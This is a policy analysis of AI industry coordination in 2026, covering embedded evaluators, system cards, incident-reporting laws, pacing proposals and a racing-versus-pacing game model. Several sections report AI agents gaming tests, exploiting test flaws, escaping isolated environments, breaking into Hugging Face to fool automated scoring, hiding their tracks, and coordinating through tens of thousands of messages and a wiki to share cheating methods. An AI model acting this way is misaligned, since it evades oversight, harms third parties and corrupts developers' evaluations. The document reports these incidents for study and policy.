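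The November pilots have written rules on contact with employees. Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and it can ask OpenAI to approve more. If anyone else approaches, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. These rules protect employees from accidentally sharing something they shouldn't. They also make it hard for an employee to raise a concern about OpenAI without OpenAI finding out, and hearing such concerns might be one of the main benefits of having an evaluator on site.

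### Copying a rival and following a convention

Amodei attributes the spread of such practices to a "race to the top," in which a company adopts a responsible practice, people want to work there because of it, and rivals copy it to compete for them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which practice had made them choose Anthropic. "Almost without fail," he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice once a few candidates had done so. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei adds that a company's example has the most influence when the company is also the industry leader.

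Embedding evaluators could work very well without producing a convention. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it costs a company 3 units and can bring in 5 for one of three reasons.

| Why the practice pays | Net gain if no rival does it | Net gain if every rival does it |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits favor any company that does it | +2 | +2 |
| Recruits favor only a company that stands out | +2 | −3 |
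| The findings are useful only alongside findings about rivals | −3 | +2 |

In the first row, every company embeds evaluators whatever the others do. The practice spreads to the whole industry but would collapse if recruits lost interest. In the second row, the practice starts easily and then stalls, because each new adopter makes it less distinctive. Only the third row resembles a convention, because no company wants to start alone or to stop once all have started. Companies in the third row also want their rivals to conform, as Lewis's definition requires, whereas a company competing for recruits would rather keep the advantage to itself.

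Anthropic's commitment did not depend on its rivals, so Anthropic wasn't following a convention when it made it. OpenAI's motives are less clear. Altman's pledge came soon after Anthropic's, which fits Amodei's account. But the Hugging Face attack had just embarrassed OpenAI, and the White House Accord soon asked for something similar, so OpenAI might have made a similar pledge even without competition for staff. Amodei's evidence is one executive's recollection, and he has an interest in the theory because it is also his case for Anthropic's existence. Hiring records would be better evidence. If the race to the top is real, companies that often lose candidates to Anthropic should copy its practices sooner than companies that rarely do, and candidates should mention those practices when they decline other companies' offers.

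A convention would be easier to identify if one influence changed while the others stayed the same. If public interest in outside evaluators faded and companies kept them because their rivals did, that would suggest a convention. So would OpenAI ending its program after Anthropic ended its own, even though recruits still cared about such programs. The terms of access also offer evidence. A company that wants public approval mainly needs to match its rivals' announcements, while companies that want to compare findings need similar access and publishing rules. So far the terms differ a good deal, which looks more like competition, though the practice is new and may not have settled yet.

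One kind of practice can also become the other, just as an agreement became a convention among Lewis's campers. Recruits might start embedded evaluation, and companies might later use the findings to decide how much to trust one another. For example, Anthropic could use METR's work at OpenAI to judge whether its own promise to match careful competitors applies.

### Making results comparable

For that to work, findings about different companies have to be comparable, which is surprisingly difficult even for a simple test score. Modern models work through long tasks using a harness, the software that gives them tools, records what they have done and lets them retry. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) collects examples of how much the test setup matters. When the UK institute let models use 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) instead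 of 10 million on simulated cyberattacks, performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising. If one company's evaluator stopped at the lower figure and another's at the higher, the first company's model could look safer just because its evaluator had allowed it fewer tokens.

Scores can also be wrong in ways that only a close reading reveals. METR measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a given reliability. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was initially about 13 hours, but reviewers found that the model had earned some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate was about 6 hours. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately fail a test if a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52 percent of those samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a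 test of its alignment. An evaluator without access to the reasoning would have seen the correct answers but not the signs of suspicion.

OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success along with the success rate. Suppose model A completes an attack in 20 percent of attempts at $500 each, and model B in 5 percent at $20 each. A succeeds four times as often, but a success costs an average of $500 ÷ 0.20 = $2,500 with A and $20 ÷ 0.05 = $400 with B, so a criminal who can afford to keep trying would choose B.

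No common setup is best for both comparing models fairly and measuring how dangerous each one can be. To compare two models, an evaluator should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use the same harness, or the same few, for both. To find the worst a model can do, the evaluator should use whatever harness suits that model best. Developers therefore have to agree on what they want to learn before they can agree on how to test. They may also disagree about whose tools to use. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its own coding agent, and suggests Codex's open-source version as one possible harness for comparing different companies' models. That may be sensible, but it is also what the earlier game, in which each company preferred its own test, would predict.

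Several organizations have published parts of a common method. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a brief on early best practices for safety evaluations in 2024. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the conditions evaluators work under, and Transluce will use it to document its pilot at OpenAI. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state specific safety claims that evaluators then try to verify or disprove. METR has published guides to assessing a developer's alignment, its control over its internal agents, and how much AI is speeding up its research.

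These documents cover different parts of the problem, and the part embedded evaluators most need is not the best developed. OpenAI's playbook addresses what models can do and how well safeguards hold, but it explicitly leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, which is the main subject of OpenAI's own pilots. METR may supply the common method by default, since it is due to assess both OpenAI and Anthropic. But its access at OpenAI centers on one training run, so if it finds fewer problems there than at Anthropic, that may be because it saw less of the company.

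## Public reports on models, risks and incidents

Only two companies have embedded evaluators so far. Most of what developers know about one another's safety work comes from reports they publish about themselves. The most familiar is the system card, which describes how a company tested a new model, what risks it found and what safeguards it added. It is easy to notice when a released model has no card, but much harder to notice when an incident goes unreported, because a company that hides an accident looks the same from outside as one that hasn't had any.

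### How system cards became expected

In 2019, researchers led by Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, proposed that developers publish a short "model card" with every machine learning model, explaining what it was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. OpenAI extended the idea to cover risks and safeguards and published system cards for the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and for GPT-4 in March 2023. That July, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies promised the White House to report publicly on significant new models. Developers made similar promises under an international code of conduct that October and at the Seoul summit in 2024.

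None of these promises was legally binding, and they left companies a lot of room to decide what to include in a report. But by the spring of 2025, companies were publishing cards regularly enough that people noticed when one was missing.

### Three disputed releases

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview in March 2025 without a model card. The newsletter Transformer called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all published cards with their models. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google published a card about three weeks after the release. Kahn and Nolan (2025) quoted a governance expert who called it "meager" and "worrisome." In May, Google said a fuller technical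 report would come with the final version.

In August, British lawmakers were still accusing Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. The company told Fortune (2025) that it was keeping its public commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model. It conceded nothing, but it seems to have changed its practice. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists Gemini 3 Pro with the date November 18, 2025, and Gemini 3 Flash with December 17, 2025, the same days Google released those models.

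OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, also without a card. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model" and so wouldn't get one. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that system cards were the industry's main tool for transparency, and noted that each company could decide for itself whether a model needed one. OpenAI did not change its decision on GPT-4.1, but that November it did cover GPT-5.1, which was only an update to GPT-5, in an addendum to an existing card.

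xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 with no card at all. This time safety researchers at rival companies objected publicly, including Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but it hadn't published the results. It released a card on August 20, six weeks after the launch, and published one for Grok 4.1 in November.

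Google and OpenAI defended themselves by arguing about which releases needed a full report. Neither argued that developers were free to publish nothing, which suggests that both accepted the norm and wanted an exception to it. But a company can easily claim these exceptions when it suits them, by calling a widely available model a preview or deciding that a strong one isn't at the frontier.

These cases also help apply the fourth test drawn from Lewis, which is whether a practice survives a visible breach. Three large developers skipped a card within four months, but the others kept publishing theirs. Critics treated each case as a violation, and two of the three companies eventually published what was missing. New laws may explain some of the later improvement, since European duties took effect in August 2025 and California passed its law in September, but they can't easily explain why Google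 published its first, late card in April, before either.

### What became law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI call for large developers to write a safety framework and report serious incidents. All three define the models they cover partly by training compute.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes effect** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
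| **Main documents** | Public framework, and a public report with each new frontier model | Public framework | Framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where needed |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

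The EU code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. The code describes one way to meet duties that are binding under the AI Act, which also provides for fines.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* made part of the older practice compulsory. A developer must publish its report by the time it releases the model, so a delay like Google's would now be unlawful for a model the law covers. But according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, and an explanation with little detail might well be enough. The law also requires large developers to describe how they approach incorporating national and international standards and the industry's consensus on best practice. If developers agree on a common format for system cards, each of them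 will probably have to explain its approach to using that format.

Companies already report more than SB 53 requires. The law covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but OpenAI's addendum for GPT-5.1 reports tests for emotional dependence on the model and for its handling of users who show signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI must have had another reason to report these tests, such as public concern.

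It isn't clear yet how strictly California will enforce the law. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI believes it complied, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested on how well they could carry out cyberattacks, with the safeguards OpenAI uses in public products turned off. They were not supposed to have internet access but got online, and most of the break-in took place between July 11 and 13. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describe what the two companies knew and when.

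- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it.
- **July 17:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its own data.
- **July 19:** An alert inside OpenAI led it to investigate its own agents.
- **July 20:** OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in that investigation. Hugging Face had already done so, and OpenAI realized that both companies were investigating the same attack.
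- **July 21:** OpenAI told the public.

Paganini (2026), summarizing Reuters' reporting, notes that the FBI had known about the attack for some time and Hugging Face had contained it by the time OpenAI understood its own role.

OpenAI disclosed its role impressively quickly, within about a day of discovering it, but this was an easy case for disclosure. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping its part secret. Three days later, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that others in the industry wanted a fuller account. On July 28, OpenAI added details, including that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services. It published a technical report on August 26.

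### What METR added

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to examine how the agents had behaved. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there in all. OpenAI also gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

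METR also corrected OpenAI's explanation of why the agents broke in. In July, OpenAI (2026) had written that they did so to obtain the solutions to a test. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and broke in mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. METR also found that they put a lot of effort into hiding what they had done.

That difference matters for the law. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident identically, in four categories. Three require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Writing in July, Arnold and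 Llerena could not tell from public information whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Evidence from METR that they had done so came out only in late August. A company may therefore need a long investigation to learn whether it had to report an incident, although reports are supposed to prompt investigations.

Even with evidence of deception, the break-in might not have shown a large enough increase in catastrophic risk to require a report. A California emergency services official told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for one, according to Mission Local.

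OpenAI also set limits on METR's investigation. The researchers could not examine a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the text, none hid anything important to its conclusions. It also disclosed that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting in outside investigators again, and that this affected some judgment calls about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. David Krueger of the University of Montreal made a similar criticism in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, arguing that such groups depend on a company's goodwill for access. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of incidents, which METR estimates could take weeks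 or months.

### What other companies disclosed

Several more incidents became public over the next two months.

| Developer | Incident | Made public | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models broke into three organizations, from April on | July 30 | OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records |
| Meta | A model hacked another company | August 5 | Disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic |
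| OpenAI | Agents used a German wiki to share ways of cheating on tests | Early September | Reuters reported it |
| OpenAI | Six cases of models misbehaving, the earliest from October 2025 | September 16 | OpenAI wrote its own disclosure policy |
| Google | Gemini broke into three companies in May | September 18 | *The Wall Street Journal* reported it |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching 141,006 test runs on July 23, found the three incidents by the next day and notified the affected organizations on July 27. The two organizations it could reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its own report and encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Its first search had missed the relevant records,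 and it came across them only while collecting material for METR.

*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Meta's announcement came within a week of Anthropic's. Three rival developers had now disclosed incidents, and if a convention was forming, Google was the obvious company to disclose next. All three of Google's incidents, and all three that Anthropic disclosed in July, had happened in tests run by the same outside firm, Irregular. Irregular said it had notified the relevant developers in late July (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Google disclosed its incidents about seven weeks later, only after a newspaper asked about them.

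According to Willison (2026), Google said the incidents didn't warrant public disclosure because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped as soon as it identified a company as real. That reasoning has some merit, but Anthropic disclosed a case in which its newest model had also stopped when it identified its target as real.

OpenAI's agents made thousands of edits to a little-used programming wiki, and Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks. OpenAI answered that it had considered this a case of misalignment like others it had already shared, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed the EU code, which sets reporting deadlines, but agrees that an episode with no security breach or measurable harm doesn't fit the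 code's categories cleanly. OpenAI sent the European Commission a report about the wiki, but the Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived.

OpenAI then published its own standard on September 16. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and can appeal to senior leaders if overruled. OpenAI will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, while complicated cases may take longer. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin (2026) that the company hoped the policy would inform shared standards and regulations. Now that OpenAI has started disclosing its own failures, it has good reason to want its rivals to do the same. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company has also asked California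 to strengthen SB 53, which it once opposed.

### Planning for the next warning

Even a prompt report does little good if nobody knows what to do with it. Mengesha argues that safety frameworks concentrate on preventing failures and neglect what happens when prevention fails. A company's thresholds trigger steps inside that company, such as better security or a delayed release, but don't cover what rivals, cloud providers or governments should do. If a model copied itself to an outside server but failed to do anything more, developers would have no common term for how serious that was and no agreed list of people to call, and none would know how the others would respond.

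Other high-risk fields have agreed in advance on how to report incidents. Under the International Health Regulations, countries have to notify the World Health Organization of certain outbreaks within a fixed time. Nuclear operators classify accidents on a common scale so they don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players stopped contributing enough to avert a catastrophe when they were unsure where the danger began.

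As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a "note-exchange," in which each company would tell the others in advance what it would do in certain situations and how it would decide. The public registry of response plans described earlier is one way to organize this. For example, a company could promise to halt its own similar tests within a day and search its records if a rival's agents escape from a test. Anthropic did almost exactly that in July, but nobody could have counted on it beforehand. Google might have found its May incidents sooner under such a plan, and its rivals would have known to ask about the results.

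The exchange could start with a few willing companies, and their procedures would only have to be compatible, not identical. Mengesha thinks openness might improve coordination substantially even without legal commitments. But Mengesha acknowledges that companies could file impressive plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out, or mistake having a plan for being prepared.

The Hugging Face case shows a more basic limit, which is that a plan for escaped agents can't start until somebody notices the escape. With a list of contacts and an agreed request to check for runaway agents, the two companies might have worked out who was responsible a few days sooner. But the worst of the attack was over by July 13, a week before OpenAI learned that its agents were behind it.

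### Is reporting easier to make conventional?

Publishing a system card is an easier convention to establish than a capability threshold. Rivals can see that a card is missing without testing the model, and writing one is a small burden compared with delaying a release. Publishing a card also requires little change from a company, which can describe weak safeguards accurately and release the model anyway. Getting companies to run and report comparable tests is harder, because readers can see that a card exists but not which bad results the company left out.

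Incident reports are hard to check and damaging to the companies that publish them. Arnold and Llerena warn that under a voluntary system, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company that hides an incident loses 10 units if somebody finds out and nothing otherwise, and that the chance of discovery is 30 percent. It then loses 3 units on average by hiding the incident. If it discloses, it loses 4 when its rivals stay silent, because it alone looks reckless, but only 2 when they disclose similar incidents. Each company will therefore disclose if it expects the others to, and hide the incident otherwise. Universal disclosure and universal silence are both stable, so a convention could solve this coordination problem.

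However, a developer's best choice depends on what its rivals do only when the chance of discovery is between 20 and 40 percent. Below that range, it is better off hiding even if every rival discloses, and above it, it is better off disclosing even if none of them do. The chance of discovery is close to 100 percent for a missing system card but could be very low for an intrusion that the victim never noticed, which may be why Anthropic's example was enough for some companies and not for others.

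The incident laws do less than they could to change this. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page from Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, describes a confidential channel for incident reports, and reports under the EU code also go to officials instead of the public. Confidentiality may make companies more willing to report, but it prevents them from seeing whether their rivals do. A public notice that a company had filed a report, without the sensitive details, would give them some of that information. Whistleblowers, embedded evaluators and testing firms that work for several developers can also make hiding information riskier.

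Developers also need to agree on what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. A similar rule would have covered Google's three intrusions, whether or not Gemini stopped in time. An even simpler rule would require a report whenever a model enters a real organization's systems without permission. A company could apply that rule on the day it discovered the intrusion, before anyone had worked out why the model did it or how much damage it caused.

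## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development together

During 2026 several developers began to discuss what they called pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Pacing demands much more of a company than publishing a system card or an incident report, which it can do without slowing development. A company that slows down alone may fall behind, so pacing depends more than most safety practices on what each company expects the others to do.

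### Amodei's two essays

Pressure to slow down was building before any chief executive had a plan. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Leo Gao of OpenAI, a signatory, compared what was coming to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on September 9 that Jakub Pachocki also thought labs might need to slow down, because research was becoming automated and monitoring less reliable.

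Three days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, which had convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

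The first step of his plan was embedded evaluators, which Anthropic could adopt alone. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress." They would need government support for some of this, partly because antitrust law might bar an agreed pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had warned of that in June. In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

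Amodei does not want development to stop. He thinks the pause that some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He thinks researchers can learn much more from current models. If slowing down gave companies "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, and they spent it on alignment, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk.

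His November essay outlined legislation that would require a company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to help develop future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports that the government would also set the pace by stopping companies from training or releasing a model whose abilities had passed certain thresholds if safety and security had not kept up.

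A waiting period has some of the qualities of a good convention. Its length is arbitrary within limits, and an evaluator inside the company could check a date more easily than a capability. But there are several rival proposals. Pachocki suggested limits based on pretraining loss, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. People who all want to slow down still have to agree on what to slow, like the two companies that each preferred their own biology test.

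### How the other companies responded

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. on a Saturday and that three other AI leaders responded that day. About an hour later, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Musk runs SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, and had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m., Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chairman of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct and the details needed working through.

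Industry leaders differed a good deal on the details. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collected their positions a few days later. Altman expected progress to remain rapid but slower than it could have been, because monitoring and safety cases are expensive. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wanted compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Musk had suggested over the summer that competitors get a week or two to review one another's new models, since they have the expertise and "an incentive to keep the others honest." Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but didn't want a handful of companies to control it.

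Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and can set its own pace. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, thought market forces were enough. Zuckerberg's refusal is the more serious problem for a convention, because Meta trains frontier models itself.

A company gives up almost nothing by endorsing pacing. As in Aumann's argument about promises, even a company that intends to race wants its rivals to slow down, so it has a reason to praise the idea. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, made a similar point that night when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture," meaning an attempt to get rules that protect the leading companies.

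### Two pauses and a delay

OpenAI had already slowed down by then. On August 7, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was pausing some work on Astra because it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On August 18, OpenAI cited that evidence and the Hugging Face incident as signs of growing risk. It paused frontier training efforts and moved resources toward safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

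The security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient, as Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. On September 20, an agent in a supposedly isolated training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI abandoned the affected training run and paused training, evaluation and any use of tools by its newest models until October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, says that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access.

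On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work that advances the frontier to projects such as alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving later ones. Anthropic described this shorter version of the waiting period as an experiment.

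### How much time this buys

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's modeling suggests a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a figure the group considers slightly too low. The delay holds up one training run while Anthropic's other research continues.

Waiting periods do better because they slow the process by which each model helps build the next. The table gives Lifland's medians, which assume the rule applies throughout the period of rapid automation.

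| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found similar delays for superintelligence, with a 60-day wait adding 126 days and a 14-day wait adding 37. They used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so this is hardly independent confirmation. They attribute the short delays to researchers continuing to use the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All of these estimates are well below Amodei's extra year or two.

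The estimates don't measure how much safer Anthropic's next model will be. Fixing the company's security before the weights exist may make them harder to steal, which would help even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. The delay could also matter more as a signal than as a slowdown. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is substantial when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If rivals saw Anthropic give up that time and slowed down too, the combined effect could be much larger.

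### A model of racing and pacing

Twelve days after Amodei's first essay, the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia completed *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), a paper on when profit-seeking companies would voluntarily slow down. The paper considers two firms that can change speed at any time.

- **Speed and capability.** Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability, A₁ or A₂, is the total of its past speeds. The frontier, A, is the higher of the two.
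- **Safety.** X is the level of capability that current safety methods can handle. It rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1. Firms that keep exactly to this rate are pacing.
- **Risk.** D = A − X is how far the frontier has run ahead of safety. If D is zero or less, there is no danger. If D is positive, a disaster can strike at a rate λ per unit of time, called the hazard, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. In the simplest case, the hazard is the same number, λ₀, whenever D is positive.
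- **Profit.** Firm 1 earns e^(αA₁ − βA₂) at each moment, and firm 2 the reverse. The number α is how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β is how strongly its rival's capability lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.
- **Patience.** r is the rate at which firms discount future profits. It must exceed α − β, or the value of racing forever without a disaster would be infinite.

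Suppose both firms start exactly at the safety threshold, each earning 1. If both pace, their capabilities grow at rate g, so profits grow at rate g(α − β) and there is no risk. Adding up all future profits, discounted at r, gives

value of joint pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow faster, at rate α − β. But the frontier moves ahead of safety at once, and the chance that no disaster has happened by time t is e^(−λ₀t). The hazard therefore acts like extra discounting:

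value of joint racing = 1 / (r + λ₀ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger, that is, when r − g(α − β) ≤ r + λ₀ − (α − β). Canceling r and rearranging gives

λ₀ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The left side is the risk that pacing avoids, and the right side is the growth in profits that it gives up.

If r = 0.2, α − β = 0.1 and g = 0.5, joint pacing is worth 1 / (0.2 − 0.05) = 6.67. With a hazard of 0.08, joint racing is worth 1 / (0.2 + 0.08 − 0.1) = 5.56, so both firms would rather pace. With a hazard of 0.03, joint racing is worth 1 / (0.2 + 0.03 − 0.1) = 7.69, so both would rather race. Pacing and racing are worth the same at a hazard of 0.05.

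This calculation compares only joint outcomes. It shows which outcome the firms would choose if they could choose together, but not whether either firm would stick to it if it could change its own speed alone.

### When racing and pacing are both stable

Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which neither firm could do better by changing its plan, whatever position the two have reached. There are two cutoffs. The last column is for assumed values of α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, with g still 0.5.

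| Hazard | Equilibria | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but no permanent pacing from the safety threshold | Below 0.05 |
| Between the cutoffs, or equal to either | Both racing and pacing | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing | Above 0.10 |

If the hazard rises as the frontier advances, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard," the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

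The lower cutoff is the one derived above. A firm that races forever gets at least the joint racing payoff whatever its rival does, because it sets the frontier itself and a slower rival only increases its profit. So if joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, neither firm will keep pacing. The upper cutoff is higher because a leader that slows down while its rival races loses the growth from its own capability, α, without gaining β from a slower rival, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is larger.

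At intermediate risk, the companies are in an assurance game. A shared standard could help them settle on pacing instead of racing by defining when capability has outrun safety and giving each company a reason to expect the others to slow down at that point. At low risk, such as a hazard of 0.03, a standard couldn't sustain pacing because a company would gain by ignoring it even if all the others complied.

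When risk is low in this model, both firms earn more by racing together than by slowing together, so the slowdown isn't quite the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described. Racing may still harm everyone else, since the model counts a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took account of harm to society, so a law that made developers pay for more of that harm could move them into the range where a standard works.

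Slowing down first can also be worth the risk. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, at intermediate risk, a leader at the safety threshold paces while its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader's total payoff is 0.3396, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would have received by racing from the start. If the rival paces instead, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370. Slowing down therefore has the higher expected payoff if the leader sees more than about a 17 percent chance that its rival will join, far below the two-thirds required in the earlier game between companies A and B.

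That example starts with safety fully caught up, and firms become less willing to wait as safety falls further behind. With the earlier numbers and a hazard of 0.08, treating the rates as annual, two tied firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about 1.6 years. If catching up took longer, they would race, because they would lose too much growth and face too much risk while waiting. This is a problem if Lifland's group is right that making risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because companies would then be least willing to wait when waiting mattered most.

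### Models that rivals cannot see

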